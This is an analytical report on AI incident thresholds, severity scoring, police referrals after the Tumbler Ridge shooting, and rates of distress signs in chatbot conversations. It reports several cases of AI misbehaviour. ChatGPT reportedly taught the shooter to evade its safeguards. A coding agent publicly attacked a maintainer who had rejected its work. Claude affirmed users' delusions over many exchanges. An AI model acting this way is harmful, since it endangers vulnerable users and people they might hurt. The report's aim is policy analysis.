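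There are fair reasons not to publish a single pass mark. Developers build these tests from unusually difficult conversations, so a score of 90% does not mean that one in ten vulnerable users gets a bad reply. The tests also change, and a mark set for one version may be meaningless for the next. A developer could avoid both problems by promising that no new model will do worse than the one it replaces on the same test, and by publishing both scores. OpenAI's reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies sometimes hold models back even without a published pass mark.

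### From a flagged chat to the police

Once a model is in use, the developer also has to make decisions about individual users. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said in 2025 that if a user talks about self-harm, ChatGPT should acknowledge the person's feelings and point to sources of help. OpenAI said it was not referring these cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Under the same procedure, if the system detects that a user is planning to hurt someone else, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can report the user to the police if they find an imminent threat to others.

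Reviewers can also ban a user without telling the police, as OpenAI did in a case recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the chats and debated whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI's rule for doing so at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it found no credible or imminent planning.

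On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Eight deaths are far below both of OpenAI's thresholds for severe harm, so only its everyday rules applied.

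OpenAI faces two separate complaints in this case. One is about how it handled the warning, which was a decision made by people and is the reason the AI Incident Database included the case. The other is that the chatbot itself helped the shooter. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that the journalist who revealed some of the chats found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. A better referral rule would address only the first complaint.

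### What OpenAI changed

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* describes the main points of the letter:

- Reviewers could now take account of the fact that a dangerous user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack.
- Mental-health and behavioural specialists now helped with difficult cases.
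- OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.
- It would get better at detecting banned users who return, because the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It had been refining those criteria over "the past several months", so at least some of the work probably came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI apparently didn't use what it had learned to recheck accounts it had already banned. That would have been a much smaller job than reviewing every user, and it might have brought this account back to the reviewers' attention.

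Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. Altman apologized to the town in April, and a few days later OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), on how it deals with the risk of violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticized the statement for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge. By early September there were 37 lawsuits in California over the shooting, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026). British Columbia has since sued too, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

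### False alarms and privacy

It is much easier to say in hindsight that OpenAI should have reported the shooter than to write a rule that would pick her out from everyone else who talks to a chatbot about guns. Suppose that 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning a deadly attack, and that OpenAI's software catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 120,000 harmless people, and only about one flag in 1,300 would be correct. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the harmless users and none of the attackers, the police would still receive about 1,290 names a week, including 1,200 harmless people.

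OpenAI's actual numbers are far smaller. The company made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to its own figure, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is about 15 a week, or one in the quarter for every six million weekly users. So few referrals can't be overwhelming the police with false alarms. OpenAI may well be missing people who should be referred, but nobody can tell how many from the total alone.

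Each mistaken referral can do real damage, from an awkward police visit for a novelist to a dangerous one for someone in a mental-health crisis. Even a correct referral may not prevent an attack. The police already had a history of mental-health contacts with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, so OpenAI's warning would have added to what they knew, but it may or may not have been enough to stop the attack.

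The privacy objection would hold even if every referral were correct. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some of those with violent thoughts want help controlling them. If they expect the company to call the police, they may stop talking, and then the chatbot can't steer them towards help. Referrals also bypass the checks that apply when a government asks for a user's data. Governments made 146 requests for user content in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI now volunteers more reports than that in three months, and decides on each one without a judge.

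Those are good reasons to keep the bar for referral high, but they don't justify requiring a user to state a target or a date, which a careful attacker has good reason to leave out. Deciding what to report is much easier with child abuse material because the law sets a clearer test. US law requires companies to report this material when they find it, and the material is itself illegal, so reviewers don't have to predict what a user will do next. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026.

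OpenAI could also respond to a worrying chat in ways that would harm a wrongly flagged user less than a police visit. At the end of October 2026, it said that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and would be more cautious with users whose recent chats showed warning signs. It was also working on ways for the chatbot to intervene earlier when someone was fixating on violence, including by ending the chat. Because a mistake would do less harm, OpenAI can justify taking these steps on weaker evidence. But like the ban in June 2025, they don't warn anyone who might be in danger.

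Bot Mutiny points out that the figure of 200 referrals came with no breakdown. OpenAI could publish how many cases its reviewers considered, how many they referred, and what the police found when they followed up. Only the police know what they found, so OpenAI would have to ask them. Until it does, its reviewers can't know how often they are right.

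## How is severity scored, and which serious harms do the scores miss?

Researchers at MIT rate every case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, on a single scale. They do this to try to make harms as different as a suicide, a fraud and a leak of private data comparable. The thresholds in laws and company frameworks determine when somebody has to act, but they don't help with such comparisons.

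### Five levels and thirteen kinds of harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels: Negligible, Minor, Substantial, Severe and Catastrophic. Ten categories come from the framework that Hoffmann and Frase wrote for CSET. Five of those ten are tangible (physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment). The other five are intangible (malicious content, differential treatment, and violations of rights, democratic norms or privacy). Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work, so the MIT team added the levels.

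Hoffmann and Frase mentioned psychological harm as a possible category, but CSET didn't record it when applying the framework to the database. It preferred intangible harms that were fairly common there and fairly easy to judge. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, spelled out the levels for the original ten categories when it asked experts to forecast AI harms. Four of them show how the scale works:

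| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Malicious content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or moderately offensive | None, or a contained leak of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Highly offensive content or harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
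| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Large-scale coordinated attacks or mass radicalization | Data on more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to human survival | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

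The bands are very wide. Level 4 runs from about a hundred deaths to a million. There are also gaps between bands, so a loss of $50 billion, which falls between Severe and Catastrophic, has no level. Injuries alone never rate above Minor, so the table, read literally, ranks an error that permanently disabled 5,000 people below one that killed a single person.

### Scoring a death and a case of mass image abuse

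Suppose an adult dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, and newspapers report it. One death is Level 3 for physical harm. But *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that the tracker's data contain separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. A rater who thinks the chatbot contributed only through the person's own decision might enter Level 1 for direct physical harm and Level 3 for indirect, so anyone who counts only direct harms would miss the death.

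The months of distress before the death need their own rating, under psychological harm. Most other categories are rated Negligible, which the tracker also uses when nobody has reported harm of that kind. There is no official way to combine the ratings, but MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest, which would probably make this case Level 3, or Substantial. If the same fault killed 98 more people, the case would still be Level 3.

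In one case of mass image abuse, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images, some of them showing minors. Under malicious content, targeted harassment of thousands of people is Level 3. Level 4 requires coordinated attacks, and these users acted separately. Under privacy, the level depends on how many identifiable people the images showed, and it stays at 3 up to a million. The case is most likely to reach Level 4 under human and civil rights, where that level covers systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands of people or more.

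So the rater needs a count of victims, but only a count of images is available. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak at about 6,700 images an hour. A full day at that rate would have produced about 160,000 images, but many may have shown the same person. A Level 3 rating looks well supported, and Level 4 is arguable. The images of minors also need a separate rating under child sexual exploitation and abuse.

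### What the ratings look like

Giudici and colleagues found that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents in the tracker's data for 10 June 2026, or 78%, were rated Level 1, the lowest level, for direct financial loss. Ten were rated Level 5. If the tracker uses the dollar bands in the table, each of those ten cost at least $100 billion. Hoffmann and Frase point out that trading algorithms have been involved in several market crashes, which might account for one or two of these ratings, but ten seems far too many. The rater may be overestimating losses when news reports are alarming.

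Environmental harm is at the other extreme. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* reports that an earlier version of the tracker had only one incident above Negligible for direct environmental damage. This probably reflects what journalists report as an "incident" more than it reflects AI's effect on the environment.

A language model rates the incidents, using a system that the firm Arcola AI built and runs. The tracker now has about 1,600 incidents, so reading every report by hand would be slow. The MIT team says the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but warns that some of its ratings will be wrong. The team also warns that the reports vary in quality and that voluntary reporting biases the sample, and it asks readers to treat trends as indicative.

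*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in the original ten categories. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally considered "fair", on a statistic that gives partial credit for close ratings and equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Several language models scored at least that high against the ratings the two reviewers settled on after discussion, but this offers limited reassurance because 0.31 is a low standard.

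This kind of statistic can understate agreement when most ratings are the same, because it discounts agreement that could have come from chance. Ten incidents are also too few to support a firm conclusion. But the study didn't test psychological harm, one of the hardest categories to judge. Hoffmann and Frase had already found that CSET's annotators disagreed more about intangible harms. In one of their cases, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it's debatable whether this harmed anyone.

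### Ten incidents and eight questions

A rating matters more once it determines what somebody has to do. Gomez and colleagues used the MIT scale in a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They reviewed the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the rules of other industries, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

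1. Was AI a causal factor? If it clearly wasn't, the assessor discards the case. If the evidence is weak or disputed, the case stays open.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, not even the military.
3. Has the system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or has the developer lost control? Any of these means immediate escalation.
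4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, the assessor rates the related incidents together.
5. Has the harm reached Level 4 or 5 in any category? If so, escalate.
6. Is harm spreading across borders in a way that needs international coordination? If so, escalate.
7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad that need coordination? If so, escalate.
8. Has a near miss or hazard exposed a danger that nobody has dealt with properly? If so, send an alert. Otherwise, discard the case.

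Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users make sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
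| Psychological harm to users of several companies' chatbots | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds mass-produced fake news | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites seeds AI training data with Russian disinformation | Escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
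| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI doesn't warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter | Discard |

Five incidents were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. In the first discarded case, involving ricin, nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI. The second, a military case, was included to test what happens when a law excludes military systems, as the EU AI Act does, although the framework itself has no such exclusion. In the third, the Tumbler Ridge case, Gomez and colleagues saw ChatGPT as a place where someone might have spotted the danger, not as a cause of it. The report that ChatGPT had taught the shooter to get around its safeguards could change that, since the first criterion keeps disputed cases open.

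The framework's designers also chose the incidents and made the judgement calls, and there is no independent list of cases that should have been escalated. The test can therefore expose faults in reporting rules, but it can't measure what share of serious harms those rules miss. The main faults it found were rules that apply only after harm occurs, rules that assess each case separately, thresholds nobody can test, and harms with no event to report.

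### Rules that wait for harm

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only when it results in death or injury. The developer may know about the theft within hours, but whoever has the weights may use them months later in another country, and the developer may never find out. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for this mismatch, in which the developer knows about the danger but can't see the harm, and the people who see the harm can't trace it back to the theft. The developer also has the least to gain from reporting.

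Their remedy is the third criterion, which requires no victims. It has a precedent in the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report any case of smallpox, SARS, wild poliovirus or a new type of human influenza, however mild. If countries waited to see how many people died, they would lose the time in which a warning is most useful.

A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but there is no equivalent test for "expert-level" help with a weapon. Someone would have to define that term in advance, with examples, and revise the definition as models improve. An overly sensitive trigger would also flood the authorities with chemistry questions. Stolen weights are a simpler case, because a company can establish that someone copied a file without knowing the thief's plans.

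For harm that may be irreversible, Gomez and colleagues propose starting with the worst estimate that the first reports support and lowering it as evidence comes in. This will sometimes cause false alarms, but if an incident is rated too low at the start, it may be too late to save anything by the time anyone corrects the rating.

### Rules that take each case separately

Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a cause and happen close together. If the cause is technical, such as the same faulty model, the assessor looks for related incidents within about 30 days. The window is about 60 days for incidents involving the same kind of use or user, such as teenagers with companion chatbots. It is about 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models, such as flattering users who are losing touch with reality, because that link takes longer to notice.

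The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires something similar of banks and other financial firms. They must check every month for computer failures with the same apparent root cause. If such failures within a six-month period together meet the test for a major incident, the firm must treat them as one major incident, even if none would qualify alone.

Even if deaths were grouped, many could still fall short of the severity test. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week, an assessor would find about 13 in a 90-day window. The MIT table rates 13 deaths as Level 3, the same as one death, and the test requires Level 4. Reaching Level 4 would take about a hundred deaths in the window, or more than one a day. Gomez and colleagues present their threshold as lying between the EU's standard and SB 53's much higher one. That is true for property damage, but their threshold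 for deaths is higher than SB 53's, because 51 deaths would meet SB 53's standard but are only Level 3.

The cross-border criterion would probably cover the weekly suicides anyway, since it requires escalation once harm is confirmed in two countries. Nuclear safety has a comparable rule: states must report an accident if its radiation could cross a border, even if its effects at home are mild. But few nuclear accidents meet that condition, whereas a chatbot with users worldwide can easily harm people in two countries, so the criterion, applied literally, would require escalating trivial harms too.

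Grouping incidents also requires information that no single company has. A developer can tell whether two incidents involved the same version of its own model, but only a central body with reports from every company could see that several chatbots were failing in the same way. The companies would have to describe incidents in the same terms and agree to share their reports. Even then, over a third of recent incidents can't be tied to any known developer, according to a finding that Gomez and colleagues cite.

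Even a complete set of company records would not have revealed the Russian influence campaign. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors connected its parts. To catch a similar campaign, AI regulators would need an arrangement with those institutions before it began.

### Thresholds nobody can test

The EU AI Act counts a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. A court can decide whether such a breach has happened, usually after hearing both sides. An engineer responding to a chatbot problem isn't in a position to make that judgment, and may delay the report until someone else does.

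Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on measurable stand-ins beforehand. Examples in DORA include failures that affect more than 100,000 clients, last more than 24 hours or cost more than €100,000. For a chatbot that ranks job applicants, the stand-in could be a gap in rejection rates between men and women with similar qualifications. Such a gap would be a clear reason to report and investigate, though it wouldn't prove discrimination.

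People learn to work around numerical thresholds, so thresholds should supplement the legal test, not replace it. A company that complied with a limit on rejection rates could still discriminate in the salaries its chatbot recommended. Gomez and colleagues recommend testing thresholds in tabletop exercises, where staff apply the rules to a realistic case. Two teams given the same facts might well reach different answers, and it's better to discover this before a real incident.

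### Harm without an event

Grouping incidents can't catch an ongoing harm that produces no distinct incidents. If a chatbot makes thousands of people slightly more delusional each week, there may be no single conversation, update or complaint that anyone would call an incident, and most reporting rules don't cover that kind of harm.

The alternative is tolerance-based monitoring, in which the developer keeps measuring how common a warning sign is and must report when the rate exceeds a preset limit. Gomez and colleagues suggest three kinds of limit: a sudden spike above the usual rate, an increase that lasts a set period, and an absolute ceiling for a particular harm.

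Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in every 10,000 weekly users normally show signs of psychosis, and that the developer must report if the figure reaches 6. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be an increase from 600,000 people to 720,000. If the developer checks a random sample of only 10,000 users, it has an almost 40% chance of finding six or more even if the true rate hasn't changed. In a sample of a million, it would expect to find about 500 and would be very unlikely to find 600 or more by chance.

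If a rule limits only the rate, the number of people affected can grow with the number of users. A sensible rule would also limit the total number affected, or at least require the company to publish it.

Gomez and colleagues argue that developers and regulators must first agree on what counts as each harm, then measure it continuously, and only then set limits. Companies now publish measurements only occasionally, and each chooses its own definitions. If regulators set limits first, each company will in effect choose its own baseline, and a company whose chatbot was already doing a lot of harm would have the most generous one.

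Common definitions don't remove that danger, because a baseline describes what usually happens, whether or not it is acceptable. A tolerance of 6 in 10,000 could easily be taken as approval of the existing 5. To avoid this, a regulator could lower the limit every year, as regulators sometimes do for pollution, or require the company to explain the existing rate as well as any increase.

### Two problems with the psychological case

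Psychological harm to chatbot users is the strongest example of a standing condition in the test, but its scoring is the weakest. Gomez and colleagues report that this harm reached no higher than Level 3 in any category, yet they escalated it on its aggregate severity. Their rule requires Level 4 or 5 in at least one category, even for a group of incidents.

Perhaps they meant that each case was Level 3 but that together the cases reached Level 4. To show this, they would have to say which category they used and how they added up the cases. Level 4 for physical harm would require about a hundred deaths, and they mention "hospitalisations and deaths" without a number. Their framework's categories don't include psychological harm, so they couldn't score much of the distress. The cross-border criterion would have led to the same outcome more simply, given confirmed harm in at least two countries.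 Escalation may well be right, but aggregate severity doesn't justify it under the published rule.

Gomez and colleagues also misstate a figure, writing that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". OpenAI gave a figure of that size for possible signs of psychosis or mania alone, so a group that also included people with suicidal thoughts would be larger. The slip is small, but a monitoring system that made it would be comparing different groups from one report to the next. Both figures count users whose conversations showed signs of trouble, not users whom ChatGPT had injured, and a severity scale needs to separate the two.

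### Adjusting for who is hurt

How harmful a reply is depends partly on who receives it. A chatbot that plays along with a story about secret messages on television may amuse a novelist but worsen another user's psychosis. Gomez and colleagues would raise the severity rating when the people affected are especially vulnerable. Developers already estimate some users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but don't use this information when rating incidents.

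Raising the rating by one level for vulnerable victims would move the sexualised images of children from Level 3 to Level 4, which would trigger escalation. Most people would accept that, but the same change would give the death of one child the same rating as the deaths of a hundred adults. Because the bands are so wide, it would be safer to set a lower reporting threshold for vulnerable people than to change the level. For example, a regulator could require a report of any serious injury to a child and leave the severity rating unchanged.

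Either version needs an agreed list of vulnerable groups and a way to recognise their members. Age is fairly easy to define but not always easy to verify. For mental illness, the company would have to infer a diagnosis from private conversations or ask users for one, and many would object to both. An investigator could avoid most of these problems by using medical records, shared with the family's agreement, to establish vulnerability after an incident. This would improve the rating but wouldn't help with early warning.

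### The price of a single scale

Gomez and colleagues concede that ranking deaths, distress and damage to democracy on one scale involves value judgments, and that harms that are easy to count will tend to get more attention. A critic could go further and say that the scale makes these judgments look like measurements. Level 4 on the MIT table begins at about 100 deaths or a loss of $100 million, which in effect equates one death with a loss of $1 million, although nobody at MIT claims that a life is worth that amount.

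This objection applies equally to every threshold that pairs a number of deaths with a dollar amount. SB 53 pairs more than 50 deaths or serious injuries with $1 billion, or about $20 million a person. OpenAI's definition of severe harm pairs thousands of deaths or grave injuries with hundreds of billions of dollars, which is very roughly $100 million a person. These ratios are crude, and none of the thresholds was meant to put a price on death or injury. But anyone can calculate the ratios and argue about them, which would be impossible if officials decided each case on its merits.

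The objection is stronger when somebody turns the ratings into a single ranking of harms. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary, and that it is safer to use only their order. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 may not be as big as the step from Level 3 to Level 4. But even when only the order is used, the ranking depends on the method. When Giudici and colleagues measured how far each category's direct ratings leaned towards the high end, malicious content came first and environmental harm last. The two swapped places when they measured how concentrated the ratings were across direct, indirect and inferred harm.

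The second result arose because almost all the ratings for environmental harm were at the bottom of the scale. The category scored 0.4612 on one of the concentration measures, and it would have scored 0.4619 if every incident had been rated Negligible. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, but they also suggest that categories with high values may deserve a closer look when people set priorities. A minister who saw only the ranking could easily direct money to the wrong harms.

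Keeping the categories separate, as the tracker does, avoids that mistake, but it works only if each serious harm has a category with usable levels. Levels for psychological harm need to be based on verifiable outcomes, such as a hospital stay, months off work or the loss of custody of a child, and on the number of people affected. Hospitals, employers and families hold most of that information, and very little of it will reach a language model that reads news reports.

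## How often do chatbot conversations go seriously wrong, and is the rate rising?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched their chatbots' conversations for signs of serious trouble and found such signs in well under 1% of users or conversations. Neither counted injuries. Whether the problem is getting worse depends on what one counts, because far more vulnerable people talk to chatbots than two years ago, but the replies they get have probably improved.

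### OpenAI's weekly figures

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentage of users or messages that showed each of three warning signs in a given week. The last column of the table below applies these percentages to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
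|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total. The message share for suicide also includes implicit signs, which the user share leaves out.

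These figures include people based on what they type, regardless of how ChatGPT replies. Someone who describes a suicide plan is counted once, whether they then call a crisis line or die that night. Someone who is harmed by following bad medical advice isn't counted. Counts of this kind can't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents didn't know how badly she was suffering, and her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. If OpenAI had been measuring at the time, she would presumably have been among the several hundred thousand people counted that week, and the figure would not have distinguished her from those who recovered.

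In August 2026 NPR applied OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week. With 1.2 billion users, the total would be 1.8 million. But the percentage dates from October 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer one, though it warned that its estimates "may change materially". Totals calculated this way will rise as the number of users grows, even if the actual percentage has fallen.

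A weekly figure is also a poor guide to a whole year. The yearly share must lie between 0.15%, if the same people show suicidal signs every week, and 7.8%, if they are different people each week. Where it falls matters because people who are ill for years need different help from people in a sudden crisis.

### Finding seven people in ten thousand

OpenAI uses software to flag these conversations, and explains in a footnote that it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. The false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases, as they can in the search for people planning attacks.

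Suppose that 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches 90% of them, or 630 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. More than 60% of the roughly 1,630 people flagged would then show no such signs. A company that reported the flagged share as the prevalence would report 0.163%, more than twice the true figure.

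Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *s* the share of true cases that the detector catches, and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. The share of users flagged, *q*, is then:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.00163 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) comes to 0.0007, which is the 0.07% we started with.

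The weak point is the subtraction on the top line. When the condition is rare, *q* and *f* are both tiny and may be nearly equal, so a small mistake about *f* can change the answer completely. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimates and didn't make clear whether it had corrected them. If 0.07% was the raw share flagged, and the detector catches 90% of true cases, the true prevalence could be any of these:

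| False alarms per 10,000 unaffected users | True prevalence | People a week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078% | 622,000 |
| 1 | 0.067% | 533,000 |
| 5 | 0.022% | 178,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

A false-alarm rate of seven in 10,000 would be very good for most medical tests, but here it would be enough to account for every flagged conversation. OpenAI would presumably have noticed if all of those conversations were harmless. A threefold overestimate would be much harder to notice, as would an underestimate if the detector misses more than one case in ten.

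Clinicians could narrow the range by reading a sample of flagged conversations and recording how many were real cases. Finding the cases the detector missed would take far more work. In the example, it misses 70 people among more than 998,000 unflagged users, so a reviewer picking users at random would have to check about 14,000 to find one. Reviewers would also have to read the private conversations of thousands of people who had given no cause for concern.

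False alarms also distort trends. If the true prevalence doubled to 0.14%, the flagged share would rise by only 39%, because the number of false alarms would stay about the same. If an engineer made the detector slightly more sensitive, raising the share of unaffected users it wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 0.15%, the flagged share would rise by 31% even if nobody's health had changed. To know whether the rate is rising, a developer has to run the same detector on old and new conversations, or at least measure the detector's errors each time.

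### Did ChatGPT's replies improve?

When OpenAI published its prevalence figures, it also reported results from its 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. It estimated that, compared with the version from seven weeks earlier, undesired replies had fallen by 65% in difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, by 65% in those involving suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. OpenAI counts any reply that doesn't fully meet its guidelines as undesired, so it could be anything from endorsing a delusion to leaving out a helpline.

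OpenAI reported these reductions without the starting rates. Suppose 1.2 million people a week show signs of being suicidal and each gets one reply that matters. If 10% of those replies used to be bad, a 65% reduction lowers the number of bad replies from 120,000 a week to 42,000. If 1% were bad, the number falls from 12,000 to 4,200.

Two other comparisons found smaller improvements. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies judged that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut failures by a little under half on two existing OpenAI tests of self-harm conversations.

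OpenAI's most striking result was a rise from 27% to 92% on a new mental-health test. OpenAI had built that test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the old model was almost certain to score low. Any new model would tend to score higher on such a test, even if it failed just as often overall but on different cases.

OpenAI reports that the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was undesirable 71% to 77% of the time, which it calls "fair". Whether that is much better than chance depends on how often they marked replies undesirable. If each clinician had marked half the replies at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, well below 71%. Marking one in five at random would have produced 68% agreement.

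Together, these results make it likely that the replies did improve, with the share of bad ones falling by roughly 40% to 80%. ChatGPT's audience has since grown by half. If the share of users in distress has stayed the same and the share of bad replies is still 65% lower, ChatGPT now gives about half as many bad replies in total as it did before the update. If the share is only 45% lower, it gives about a fifth fewer.

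### Newer figures measure other things

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026 that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That would cut failures from 14 in 100 replies to about one, a big change if it carries over to real conversations. The simulations don't measure how many real users are having such conversations.

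Outside testers have found faults that are harder to score. Mpathic, a company that works with AI developers, tested six leading models on 300 role plays about suicide that 50 licensed clinicians designed. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers, but they had more trouble when the risk was subtle or built up slowly (Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026)). Each role play lasted 10 to 15 turns, while some of the worst real conversations go on much longer.

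OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026, covers how much time they spend on ChatGPT. They average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without stopping, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the ones at risk are probably in that 2%, which would be up to 200,000 of every ten million. On the same day, the charity Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's alerts to parents had come late or not at all when the charity's test accounts discussed suicide. OpenAI replied that much of the testing had probably ended before the parental controls were fully active.

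### One week of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They weren't trying to count mental illness. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. They rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential:

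- **Reality distortion.** The chatbot could give the user a false picture of the world. It is severe if the chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a belief in a government plot against the user, or makes up information.
- **Value judgment distortion.** The user lets the chatbot decide what is right and wrong. It is severe if the user does this systematically.
- **Action distortion.** The user hands over decisions or messages that ought to reflect the user's own values. It is severe if this happens across many parts of life.

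They also rated four conditions that might make these distortions more likely, including the user's vulnerability. A person in an acute crisis would count as severely vulnerable.

Claude did most of the reading. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, including many about programming, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. A larger model rated and summarized the rest. The researchers then grouped the summaries by theme to study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

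Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion if it behaved like Claude and attracted similar users.

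In the worst of these conversations, Claude agreed with users over dozens of exchanges that intelligence agencies were stalking them or that they were prophets. Usually the user brought up an idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user came back with a bigger version of it. Claude seldom invented the delusion itself.

Moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Claude's overall rate could therefore fall because more programmers signed up, even if the risk to people asking about relationships stayed the same.

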